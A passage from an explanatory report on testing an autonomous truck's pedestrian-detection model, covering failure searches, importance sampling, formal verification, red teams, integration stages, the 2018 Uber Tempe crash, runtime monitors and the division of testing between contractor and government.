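| 3 | 36 km/h | 25 m | 6° | 1.4 s | 1.0 m |
| 4 | 36 km/h | 25 m | 5° | 1.6 s | None: collision |

In round 2, the program combined the speed from one scenario with the distance and sun height from another. It then lowered the sun until the model reported the person too late. With only a pass-or-fail score, the first five runs would all have passed, and the program would have had no basis for lowering the sun.

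The testers also have to rule out accidents that no model could prevent, or the program will soon put the person two metres in front of a truck travelling at full speed. They can exclude these accidents by allowing only scenarios in which the truck would stop in time if the model reported the person within 0.3 seconds. In the collision above, the truck would then have stopped 12 metres short of the person, so the late report caused the collision. The testers should then try the same scenario on a real track under a low sun, since the simulator's glare may be unrealistic. They also need to repeat the whole search after each retraining.

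### How searches compare with random tests

Naziri and Stocco compared their search with random testing. Their program, Foresee, takes a simulated drive that ended without an accident and predicts where another road user nearly crossed the car's path. It extracts about ten seconds around each near miss, makes a small change, such as replacing another vehicle with a faster one, and reruns the clip. The random version makes the same kinds of change at randomly chosen moments.

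In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the software of a commercial driverless truck in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in ahead while the researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They chose the errors at random or with one of two learning methods. Adaptive stress testing trains a program by trial and error to cause collisions, rewarding it for using likely errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly retrains a generator on the most dangerous errors found so far.

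| Study | How it chose the tests | Tests | Collisions | Per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naziri and Stocco | Random moments | 1,811 | 53 | 2.9 |
| Naziri and Stocco | Predicted near misses | 1,811 | 122 | 6.7 |
| Warner and colleagues | Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Warner and colleagues | Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 284 | 94.6 |
| Warner and colleagues | Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 9 | 3.0 |

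Foresee found more than twice as many collisions as random testing with the same number of tests. Most of the gain came from one of the two driving systems, where it found 94 collisions and random testing found 33. On the other, it found 28 against 21, a difference the researchers describe as statistically very small. Foresee also missed many failures. When the researchers tested every second of the first system's drives, they found 233 collisions. Foresee found about 40 percent as many, but took 6.4 hours instead of 66.5. Finding no failures in such a search is therefore weak evidence that the system has none.

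The comparison in the truck study leaves out the 1,000 training simulations that each learning method ran before the 300 in the table. Even so, both learning methods found collisions, while random testing had found nothing in 2,000 runs. Of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling, four were unavoidable because the truck could not brake hard enough, and the researchers attribute the other five to its planning software.

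A search can also reach a high failure count by finding the same fault repeatedly. When Warner and colleagues grouped 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing by their pattern of errors, they found only three groups. Sorokin and colleagues had a similar result in their pedestrian scenario, where a run counted as a failure if the car came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving. An ordinary search found an average of 76 failures in 360 tests, covering 60 percent of the known kinds of failure. Another search, which used a model to predict some results without simulating them, found 164 failures in 310 tests but covered only 11 percent of the kinds. The researchers' own method, which chose between a quick simulator and a detailed one for each test, found 247 failures in 410 tests and covered 94 percent.

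A buyer should ask how many different faults a search has found and whether they could plausibly occur in service. *Dynasto* (2026) evaluates its search partly this way, and reports that its search found over 22 percent more failure patterns than the comparison methods.

### Why a search result is not a failure rate

The most serious mistake is to treat the results of a search as a failure rate. In Warner and colleagues' study, a truck running the same software collided in 94.6 percent of tests under one method and in none under another, because the methods chose the sensor errors differently. The 2,000 random runs without a collision show, with 95 percent confidence, that the collision rate is below 0.15 percent under the researchers' assumptions about the errors. That limit doesn't apply to driving on real roads, because the researchers assumed the largest errors that the truck's sensor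 requirement would allow and tested only one kind of manoeuvre.

Testers can recover a failure rate by weighting the results, as they did for fog. In importance sampling, which *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) describes, each case gets its own weight. If p(x) is the probability of case x in service and q(x) the probability that the testers choose it, its weight is p(x)/q(x). With y equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimated miss rate over n tests is:

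(1/n) Σ yᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose that in one of the truck's encounters in 1,000, a person steps out under a low sun. The testers draw 400 encounters, half of them from this condition:

| Condition | Share in service | Share in test | Weight | Tests | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping out, low sun | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 200 | 60 | 0.12 |
| Everything else | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 200 | 1 | 1.998 |

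The model missed 61 people in 400 tests, or about 15 percent. Dividing the weighted total, 2.118, by 400 gives an estimated miss rate of 0.53 percent. A contractor that reported 15 percent would overstate its truck's miss rate by a factor of nearly thirty.

This estimate is still too uncertain to show that the truck meets its 1 percent limit. Nearly all of the estimate comes from the single miss in other conditions, which counts as much as 999 misses under a low sun. Without that miss, the estimate would have been 0.03 percent. Although the testers have learned a lot about low sun, they still know very little about the other conditions, which make up 99.9 percent of encounters. Given the one miss observed there, the true miss rate in those conditions could still be above 2 percent.

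Importance sampling works much better when nearly all failures occur in the conditions testers chose to test heavily. If the model missed 30 percent of people who stepped out under a low sun and missed nobody else, its overall miss rate would be 0.03 percent. A random sample of 400 encounters would probably contain no misses, while the half-and-half sample would contain about 60. A random sample would need about 235,000 encounters to estimate the rate as precisely as the half-and-half sample does.

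Like the simpler weighting by condition, the method can fail if the tests cover the real conditions poorly (*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, 2025). Testers also need to know q(x), which a search like the one for the truck doesn't normally provide because each scenario depends on the results of earlier ones. It is safer to use the search to find dangerous conditions, then draw a new set of tests with probabilities fixed in advance.

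### What formal verification can prove

All these methods test one case at a time. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a stated range. Suppose a small network computes the score 2a − b and reports a person if the score is above 0.3. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.2 and 0.4, the lowest possible score is 2(0.4) − 0.4 = 0.4, so the network will report a person for all of the infinitely many combinations in that range.

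For larger networks, many verification programs calculate such limits layer by layer. The limits tend to become looser at each layer, so they may be too loose to show whether the final score could fall below the threshold. In that case, the program divides the problem into smaller parts and tries again until it proves the condition, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. The problems described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, vary widely in size:

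| Network | Parameters | Inputs that the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Two small image classifiers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every colour value |
| Indoor object recognisers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture |

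Research groups, including some of the competing teams, proposed these problems, so the table shows what the programs attempted rather than what they proved. In the main part of the competition, the winner produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 inputs that broke the required condition. A proof that small changes don't alter a network's answer doesn't mean the network is accurate. The two small image classifiers were right on only about 60 percent of ordinary pictures.

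*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the following year's competition, still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem. One difficulty is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. An input very close to the limit may therefore break the condition on one machine but not on another. The truck's contractor would need to allow a margin for this.

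Verification is most useful when engineers can describe a realistic change with very few numbers. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) examined an airborne wildfire detector made by the defence company Elbit Systems. The researchers checked whether making a fire brighter in a given picture could ever reduce the detector's score below its starting value. Because only brightness varied, the verification programs settled every case in under five minutes. Sensor blur was much harder, although it involved only four numbers and affected a patch of five by five pixels. The manufacturer's formula for blur was too complicated for the programs, so the researchers trained another network to imitate it. Any proof about blur therefore depends on how well that network imitates the real blur.

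**Why a proof about pixels reveals little about fog.** Fog changes a picture far more than most of these proofs allow. A standard formula mixes each object's brightness J with the brightness A of the fog, where d is the distance and β the density of the fog:

I = J e^(−βd) + A (1 − e^(−βd))

Suppose a worker in a dark jacket stands 50 metres from the truck in fog with a visibility of about 100 metres, which makes β about 0.03. On a scale from 0 to 255, the jacket has a brightness of 40 and the fog 200. The fog raises the jacket's brightness in the picture to about 164, a change of 124, so a proof that covers changes of 1 or 2 doesn't apply.

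A proof that covers any change of up to 124 wouldn't solve the contractor's problem, because that range includes pictures in which the worker has vanished completely, and no model should report a person in those. The contractor could instead use the formula to verify the model for every fog density within a range. This would be more relevant, but real fog is patchy, scatters the headlights and leaves water on the lens, so the truck would still need tests in it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a trained network to represent realistic changes and acknowledges the same limit, that the guarantee is only as good as that network.

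### Deliberate attacks and red teams

Someone may also deliberately try to make the truck fail. Attackers might alter what the camera sees so that the model misses a person, poison the training data so that the model learns something harmful, or steal the model or information about its training data. Ordinary test data reveal little about these risks. A weakness that would cause one miss in a million encounters by chance could cause a miss every time once an attacker knows about it. Importance sampling can't estimate the failure rate from such attacks, because nobody knows how often an attacker will use the weakness.

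Buyers therefore use red teams, groups of specialists who play the attacker with permission. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes how to plan this work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The buyer and the team first agree on the system's purpose and how the model contributes to it. They then decide which attackers to consider, what access those attackers would have and what the team may do. For the truck, they might consider a stranger at the depot fence and a dishonest supplier of training pictures, restrict trials to a closed track with dummies, and forbid any interference with trucks in service.

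The scope should include the files, settings and data connections around the model, since an attacker may find it easier to change these than to fool the model. The team needs experts in machine learning and in attacks on it. Smith and colleagues also want it to be independent of the developers and of the people who will use the system, so that its members can report bad news without damaging their careers or working relationships. The team should still have access to the data, the source code and the developers, because it can't properly judge how the contractor collected its training data if it receives only the finished truck.

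According to Smith and colleagues, the final report should cover:

- weaknesses in the software and equipment that support the model
- the model's expected performance and how uncertain it is
- the model's own weaknesses to attack
- any private information that could leak through the model
- the effect of each weakness on the whole system and its task
- possible remedies

The buyer can decide what to correct first by looking at how each weakness affects the whole system. If an altered input hides a person from the truck's camera but the radar still stops the truck, the weakness is less urgent than one that disables both the camera and the radar. The report should also state what access an attacker would need and which parts of the system the team didn't examine, so that the buyer doesn't assume those parts are safe.

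## Testing the model inside the larger system

The test with 299 encounters counts only the model's reports. Engineers have yet to connect the model to the truck's own camera and computer, the tracking software, the radar, the brakes and the staff who supervise it. Each connection can create faults that the model alone doesn't have. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that researchers have published much on testing models alone but little on testing them within a system.

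### How installation can break a working model

The simplest fault is delay. Suppose the model takes 0.3 seconds to report a person when it runs on the contractor's office computer. At 10 metres a second, the truck would travel 3 metres before the report and another 10 while braking, or 13 metres in all. The truck's own computer is slower and also runs the mapping and radio software, so reports take half a second longer and the truck needs 18 metres to stop. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead, the truck would stop 2 metres short with the office computer's delay, but with its own computer's delay it would hit the person at about 20 km/h.

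An average can hide such delays. If 999 of 1,000 reports take 0.3 seconds and one takes 1.3 seconds, the average is 0.301 seconds. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the full distribution of delays. It also treats computing delays as a separate cause of failure, alongside errors in sensing and in the physics of the vehicle.

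The truck's camera may also differ from the one that recorded the training pictures. A person 1.7 metres tall, standing 50 metres away, might fill 34 pixels from head to foot with the contractor's original lens, but only about 20 with a wider lens chosen to see around corners of the yard. The model may never have learned to find people who appear that small, and testing it again on the old recordings would not show this.

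Developers often have to shrink a model to fit a vehicle's computer. They can round its parameters (quantisation), remove those that seem to matter least (pruning), or train a smaller model to imitate the large one (distillation). Engineers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several driverless-vehicle companies, described using these techniques and then repeating their simulation tests. The tests must be repeated even if overall accuracy barely changes. For example, the original model might give a distant person in dim light a score of 0.503, while the compressed model gives 0.498, just below the reporting threshold of 0.5. The government should therefore count misses on the compressed model, since the truck will use that version.

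Tracking software, which links the model's reports from successive pictures, can make the model's errors harmless or serious. Suppose the model misses a person in 5 percent of pictures and the truck has half a second, or ten pictures, to react. The model would miss the person in all ten pictures about once in ten trillion encounters if the misses were independent, but as often as once in twenty if they occurred together.

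The tracking rule can add misses. To avoid stopping for a single false report, the software might wait until the model has reported a person in three successive pictures. Even if misses were independent, the model would fail to report the person three times in a row within ten pictures in about 6 of every 10,000 encounters. This rule alone would put a truck without a radar over its limit of 1 in 10,000.

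Components can also disagree. The truck was expected to miss only 1 person in 10,000 because the camera and the radar each miss 1 in 100 independently, and either could trigger the brakes. Suppose an engineer tries to reduce needless stops by changing the software so that the truck brakes only when both detect something. The truck then misses about 2 people in 100, although neither component has changed.

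### Offline and online tests of the same networks

An offline test gives a model recorded or prepared inputs and checks its answers. In an online test, the model's answers control a real or simulated vehicle and so affect the model's next inputs. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on three publicly available networks that steer a car directly from camera images.

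The researchers generated 90 driving scenarios in a commercial simulator, enough to cover every pair of settings for 32 features of the road, weather, vehicle and surroundings. In the offline test, each network received pictures from a scenario and failed if its steering angles differed from the correct ones by an average of 2.5 degrees or more. In the online test, the same network steered the simulated car and failed if the car strayed more than about a metre from the centre of its lane. The researchers matched the two limits by calculating that an error of 2.5 degrees at 30 km/h would carry a car about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds.

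| Network | Passed both | Failed only online | Failed only offline | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and online tests disagreed in 46, 63 and 60 percent of scenarios for the three networks, nearly always because the offline test was too lenient. It missed 150 of the 224 online failures, or two-thirds. In the two scenarios that failed only offline, the results were close to both limits, and the researchers concluded that the car would have strayed too far if the road had been longer.

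In one scenario, a network's error was below 1 degree in every picture, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. In an online test, each small error moves the car slightly, so the next picture shows the road from the wrong position and the errors add up. This doesn't happen in an offline test because each picture comes from a correctly driven car, regardless of the network's previous output.

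Some of the gap may come from using an average as the offline measure, since small errors along a straight road can mask a large error at one bend. However, halving the permitted error didn't change the researchers' conclusion. They also looked for conditions in which the offline test would be enough, which would have saved money because an online run could take 20 to 30 minutes. No rule they found could predict with more than 71 percent accuracy whether the offline and online results would agree.

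The truck's model detects people and doesn't steer, so its errors can't accumulate in quite this way, but its output still affects its input. When the truck brakes, its nose dips and the camera points lower, which might leave a nearby person's head out of the frame. If the model then stops detecting the person, the software may release the brakes, the nose comes up, and the model detects the person again with less distance left to stop. A test on recordings from a truck that never braked could not reveal this fault.

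### From recorded data to real users

Testers usually join the parts in stages, because faults are easier to find and reproduce with fewer real components. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a 2026 survey by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, gives the usual names for the middle stages. In software-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's software runs in a simulated world. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, physical equipment such as the control computer receives simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle moves while some or all of its surroundings are simulated.

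For the truck, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What it can first reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model with recorded data | Misses and false alarms in the compressed model | Labelling; a computer can then run thousands of encounters overnight |
| Software in simulation | Bad tracking rules, conflicts between camera and radar, the effect of braking on later pictures | Building and checking the simulator; minutes per encounter |
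| Real hardware with simulated inputs | Delays, lost messages, an overheating computer | A laboratory rig and specialists; tests run no faster than real time |
| Closed track or range | Vibration, real glare, worn brakes, badly placed sensors | A truck, a crew and dummies; perhaps a few dozen encounters a day |
| Operational trial with typical users | Misplaced trust, confusing alarms, shortcuts taken by staff | Weeks of a working depot's time, and some risk to people |

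The half-second delay shows why testers can't skip a step. Tests on recorded data would not reveal it, because the model's score doesn't depend on how long it takes. A simulation might not either, since many simulators can pause the simulated world until the software responds. The delay would first appear when the contractor ran the software on the truck's own computer at normal speed. If the contractor went straight from simulation to the track, the crew would see only that the truck sometimes stopped late, and would have to work out whether the model, the computer or the brakes was the cause.

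Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the name of a test stage doesn't fully describe the test. A contractor could connect the truck's computer to a simulator, leave out the brake controller and still call this hardware-in-the-loop testing. Their survey separates six parts of a test that may each be real or simulated: the road and weather, other road users, the sensors, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its physical movement, and its computer and software. A buyer could ask for every test report to list which of these were real and which were simulated.

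The US military also tests integration separately. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has published testing frameworks that cover the model, its integration into a system, its use by people, and operational testing. After a model scores well in its own tests, the systems-integration tests check whether it still performs when it depends on the host system's hardware, software and data links.

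### Whether simulated failures recur on physical vehicles

Testers can miss real failures if a simulator is easier than reality, and they can spend time correcting faults that don't exist if it is harder or otherwise wrong. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports both problems in one set of experiments.

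Researchers drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the drives in a simulated copy. They also tried two combinations of real and simulated testing. In the first, the real car moved but its driving system received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the car used its real camera and depth sensor, and software inserted simulated objects into the data. They tested two driving systems. One was a single network that steered from camera images, and the other had separate modules for detecting obstacles, planning a path and following it.

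Both systems passed every run on an easy course. On a harder course, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and in an unfamiliar room, the failures were as follows:

| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate modules, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
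| Single network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

Testers relying on the simulation would have rejected the single network and accepted the modular system on the hard course, but the real car's results suggest the opposite choice. The racing study calls this change in ranking between simulator and vehicle a performance flip.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles instead of the detected ones. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the detection module was responsible. In the simulator, the depth sensor's data were clean enough for that module to work. The simulated car also travelled 30 percent farther than the real one at the same throttle settings, but the researchers found that sensing errors affected the car's behaviour more.

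Four failures in only eight runs fit any true failure rate from about 16 to 84 percent, so the exact match between mixed reality and the real car is partly luck. The collisions also happened at the same place on the track, which is more persuasive. The survey warns that results from small vehicles may not carry over to full-size ones, and a test of a car at walking pace on an indoor track is weak evidence of how a loaded truck would behave on wet gravel. The experiment does show that a test with a real vehicle can still be unrealistic if the sensor data are simulated.

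Engineers in the study of several companies similarly concluded from experience that a simulator good enough for testing how a vehicle plans its route may be unsuitable for testing its sensors or the timing of its hardware. Light, shadow, reflections and surface materials were especially hard to reproduce, even with newer techniques that rebuild scenes from real pictures.

Few studies check whether a simulator's safety results are correct. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 222 reported some form of measurement or validation, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses, while 107 compared the output of the sensors or detection software. A simulated image can closely resemble a real one but lack the faint glare that makes the truck's model miss a person.

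The truck's government buyer could check the verdicts directly by staging 100 encounters on the track and repeating each in the simulator. Suppose the truck fails in 10 encounters on the track and 8 in the simulator, but only 5 encounters are failures in both. Although the totals are close, the simulator has missed half of the real failures, and 3 of its 8 are false alarms. Testers could still use it to suggest cases for the track, as they did when searching for the truck's nearest accident, but they couldn't count simulated encounters towards the 299.

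### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph, or 71 km/h, with one human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, reconstructed what the system recorded:

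| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
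| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but whenever the system changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Without those positions, it couldn't determine that she was moving across the road, so it predicted her path from its current classification of her. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. The designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

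By the time the system recognised the danger, it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, which capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. At that speed, a car would need about 42 metres to stop within those limits, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching her. The radar had first detected her 3.5 seconds before braking would have had to begin.

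The system suppressed braking for one second after it recognised the emergency. Uber had added this pause to prevent false alarms from causing violent, needless stops. During the pause, the software was meant to check the hazard or find another path, and the operator was meant to take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her. When the second ended, the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because the designers hadn't programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

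The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

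A test of the sensors alone could have counted this encounter as a success, since they detected an object 5.6 seconds before the crash. Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times without revealing the fault. Pushing a dummy and a bicycle across a test track might have exposed it in an afternoon. Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The truck's testers could check for the same fault by logging every label change during an encounter and confirming that the predicted path doesn't jump.

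Conflicts between components also occur in cars already on sale, including in parts that don't use machine learning. In June 2025, Volvo recalled about 11,500 hybrid and electric cars in the United States because their software could disable the brakes. The US road safety regulator said this could happen if a driver coasted downhill for at least 1 minute 40 seconds in a mode that slows the car by recovering energy, and then pressed the brake pedal. A tester who pressed the pedal after only a minute would not have found the fault. The truck's contractor therefore has to repeat the long drives as well as the short ones when it updates the braking software, even if the camera model is unchanged.

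### Runtime assurance

Engineers can limit the damage from a faulty model by letting a simpler component overrule it. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks whether the system is about to leave a safe range and, if so, hands control to a simple backup. The US Air Force has used this method to protect F-16 pilots since 2014. Software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react in time, the software rolls it upright and pulls up.

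The truck's radar rule can serve as such a monitor. Whatever the model reports, it applies the brakes fully when the distance d to an object ahead meets this condition:

d < vt + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the truck's speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and m a safety margin. With a speed of 10 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres, the rule acts at a distance of 15 metres. When the model works, it finds people much farther away and the truck brakes gently, so the monitor rarely has to act.

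A larger margin would protect people better but would also stop the truck for every fence post near a bend. Uber's designers had the same worry about needless braking, and their answer was to delay the brakes. A safer answer is to keep the monitor simple and measure how often it stops the truck without cause. Engineers can check such a rule by ordinary software methods, but they still need to test the monitor in the truck, in several ways:

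- They replace the model with software that always reports an empty road, then drive the truck at dummies. If the contract allows the radar to miss 1 person in 100, they need 299 such trials without a miss.
- They leave the model running and drive for many hours without staging any danger, counting how often the monitor stops the truck.
- They overload or freeze the main computer. If the monitor runs on the same machine, it may freeze too, and the contractor will have to move it to a separate one.
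- They check the backup in bad conditions. On wet gravel, the loaded truck might slow by only 3 metres per second squared. The rule would still act at 15 metres, and the truck would hit the dummy at about 19 km/h.

The last test shows that a correct program can contain a wrong assumption. The contractor could either set *a* to 3 for all conditions, which would increase the rule's distance to about 22 metres, or limit the truck's speed in rain.

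Even a perfect monitor can protect only against dangers it can measure. The radar may not detect someone lying on the ground, and no monitor can stop the truck in time if a person steps out 5 metres ahead. Because the radar matters most when the camera has missed someone, testers also need to repeat some of the trials in conditions in which the camera performs poorly, such as wet fog.

The Department of Defense lists runtime assurance among its methods for testing autonomous systems. A monitor can protect a crew while they try an immature model on a test track. The crew should log every takeover by the monitor as a failure of the model, because otherwise a month without a collision may show only that the monitor works.

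### Trials with the people who will use the system

Uber relied on its operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. Video showed that while the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show, according to phone records. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and last looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB found that Uber could have checked its operators' behaviour from recordings but rarely did, and that it had removed the second operator who used to ride in each car.

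The supervisor had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that runs repeatedly without incident, so a designer who relies on a supervisor has to test the supervisor's attention as well as the machine.

Sometimes a simple calculation shows that the supervisor could not react in time. Suppose a member of the depot staff watches the truck by video and can stop it by radio. A person steps out 30 metres ahead while the truck is travelling at 10 metres a second. The truck needs 10 metres to stop, which leaves the supervisor 2 seconds to react. Ul Haq and colleagues used 2.7 seconds as a conservative reaction time for a driver who has to brake. With that reaction time, the truck would hit the person at about 30 km/h even if the supervisor never looked away, and the video link would add further delay. The government can count on the supervisor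 to deal with a truck stuck in a ditch, but not to prevent a collision like this one.

For slower dangers, such as a truck heading towards a crowded loading bay, the testers need a trial in which ordinary depot staff supervise the truck. The contractor's engineers are unsuitable because they know the truck's weaknesses and will watch for them. The trial also has to be long and mostly uneventful. If the testers stage a danger every ten minutes, the supervisors will stay more alert than they would be in service.

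That makes good evidence slow to collect. Twelve supervisors who each face one surprise a week for four weeks provide 48 results. If they deal with all 48 in time and the results are independent, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 6 percent. The results may not be independent, since a supervisor who has had one surprise will probably expect another. The testers can add simulated events through the supervisor's screen, but the department cautions that these may not capture the full complexity of real events.

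Supervisors may also trust the truck too little. If it raises several false alarms an hour, they may stop reading the alerts or override the truck by habit. Testers should check every intervention against the recordings and note whether it was needed. They should also watch the other people in the yard. Forklift drivers may learn that the truck always stops for them and start cutting in front of it, which would increase the number of encounters and so lower the maximum acceptable miss rate.

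The department suggests judging an autonomous system against the standards already used for trained human operators, where these exist and suit the task. For the truck, testers could run the same deliveries with crewed and uncrewed trucks and compare late arrivals, needless stops and near misses. The department also recommends trials that include other vehicles, both crewed and uncrewed, and the threats the system would face in service. It acknowledges that such trials need costly facilities and staff and take longer to organise, and that some threats are hard to reproduce. Planners must also decide early how people will use a system that is still changing, which the department lists as a further difficulty.

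During these trials, testers can plot serious failures or necessary interventions over time to see whether the system is improving, as reliability engineers do with hardware. If the truck's supervisors had to step in 8 times per 100 hours in the first month, 5 in the second and 3 in the third, a fitted curve might predict one intervention per 100 hours by the sixth month. But most such curves don't account for changes in the environment. If the first month was wet and the third was dry, the improvement may not last once it rains again.

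## Dividing the tests between contractor and government

The contractor's engineers know the truck's weaknesses, which makes them poor supervisors in an operational trial but the best people to find out why the model missed someone and to fix the model. Government testers can judge the results more impartially but often see less of the model and its data. The two parties therefore have to agree on who runs each test, who judges the results and how much each side shows the other.

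### Aims, access and incentives

| | Contractor testing | Government developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find and correct faults, and show the buyer that the truck works | Check the truck against its specification | Find out whether ordinary staff can do their job with it |
| Access | Everything, including failed versions | Whatever the contract provides | The finished truck, plus whatever the contract provides |
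| Incentive | The company is paid if the truck passes | The programme office wants delivery on time but earns no profit | The test agency gains nothing from a pass |
| Realism | Recordings, simulators and the company's own yard | Test tracks and planned encounters | A working depot in whatever weather comes |

A contractor's incentive can distort a result even if everyone is honest. Suppose the contractor runs 2,000 encounters and the model misses 30 people, or 1.5 percent. Engineers study the 30 misses and exclude 12 as invalid because a dummy had fallen over or mud covered the lens. The miss rate drops to 0.9 percent, just inside the limit. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but nobody looked for fallen dummies and muddy lenses among the 1,970 successes. The parties should define an invalid encounter before the test and apply the definition to every encounter.

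Government testers have incentives too. They can expect an inquiry if they approve a truck that later kills someone, but few people will blame them if they delay a good truck for a year and drivers die in the crewed convoys it would have replaced.

### How the separation hinders testing

Researchers usually test models that they built or can download. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis et al., 2024) argues that many of these researchers' methods don't suit US military programmes, in which one organisation develops the system and another tests it.

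Each side lacks information that the other has. The contractor produces a lot of evidence while developing a model, but this is usually proprietary and doesn't reach the government. The government may have data from real missions that would improve the model but be unable to share it for security reasons. The truck's contractor might know from twenty earlier versions that the model often fails to detect crouching people, while the government knows that soldiers at one depot work at night without lights. If neither tells the other, the contractor won't train the model for that depot, and the government may use its few track days to test with standing adults in daylight.

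The results are also hard to combine because each organisation tests for a different purpose and at a different fidelity (how closely the test matches the real system and its surroundings). Suppose the contractor records 15 misses in 5,000 encounters filmed with its original lens, and the government records 6 in 300 with the truck's own camera. Combining the results gives a miss rate of 0.4 percent, well below the 2 percent the government measured with the camera the truck will use.

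Seif and colleagues propose five remedies. The contractor would share summaries of its test data, and both sides would record the fidelity of every test. They would then measure how results at one fidelity relate to results at another, combine evidence from tests with different degrees of access, and develop statistical methods for merging all the evidence. For the truck, the testers could film the same 200 encounters with both lenses. If the model missed 1 person with the original lens and 5 with the truck's, the government could roughly estimate how far to discount the results of the contractor's larger test, although counts this small are very uncertain.

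The paper illustrates the first remedy with a model that finds people and vehicles in drone video. A heat map of its errors shows that most missed or incorrect detections are near the edges of the picture. The truck's contractor could provide a similar map without handing over any recordings, and the government could then stage more encounters in which people step in from the side. But a map of positions wouldn't reveal a weakness in detecting crouching people, and the contractor chooses which summaries to make, so the government still needs the right to inspect the data behind them. The paper proposes this way of sharing evidence but doesn't measure whether it finds more faults.

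### Degrees of access

Software engineers speak of black-box tests, in which testers see only what goes into a system and what comes out, and white-box tests, in which they can examine everything inside. Grey-box tests are in between. For a learned model, it helps to distinguish four degrees of access:

| What testers receive | What they can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The truck only | Stage encounters and see whether it stops | Count the model's own misses, or test it on recordings and altered pictures |
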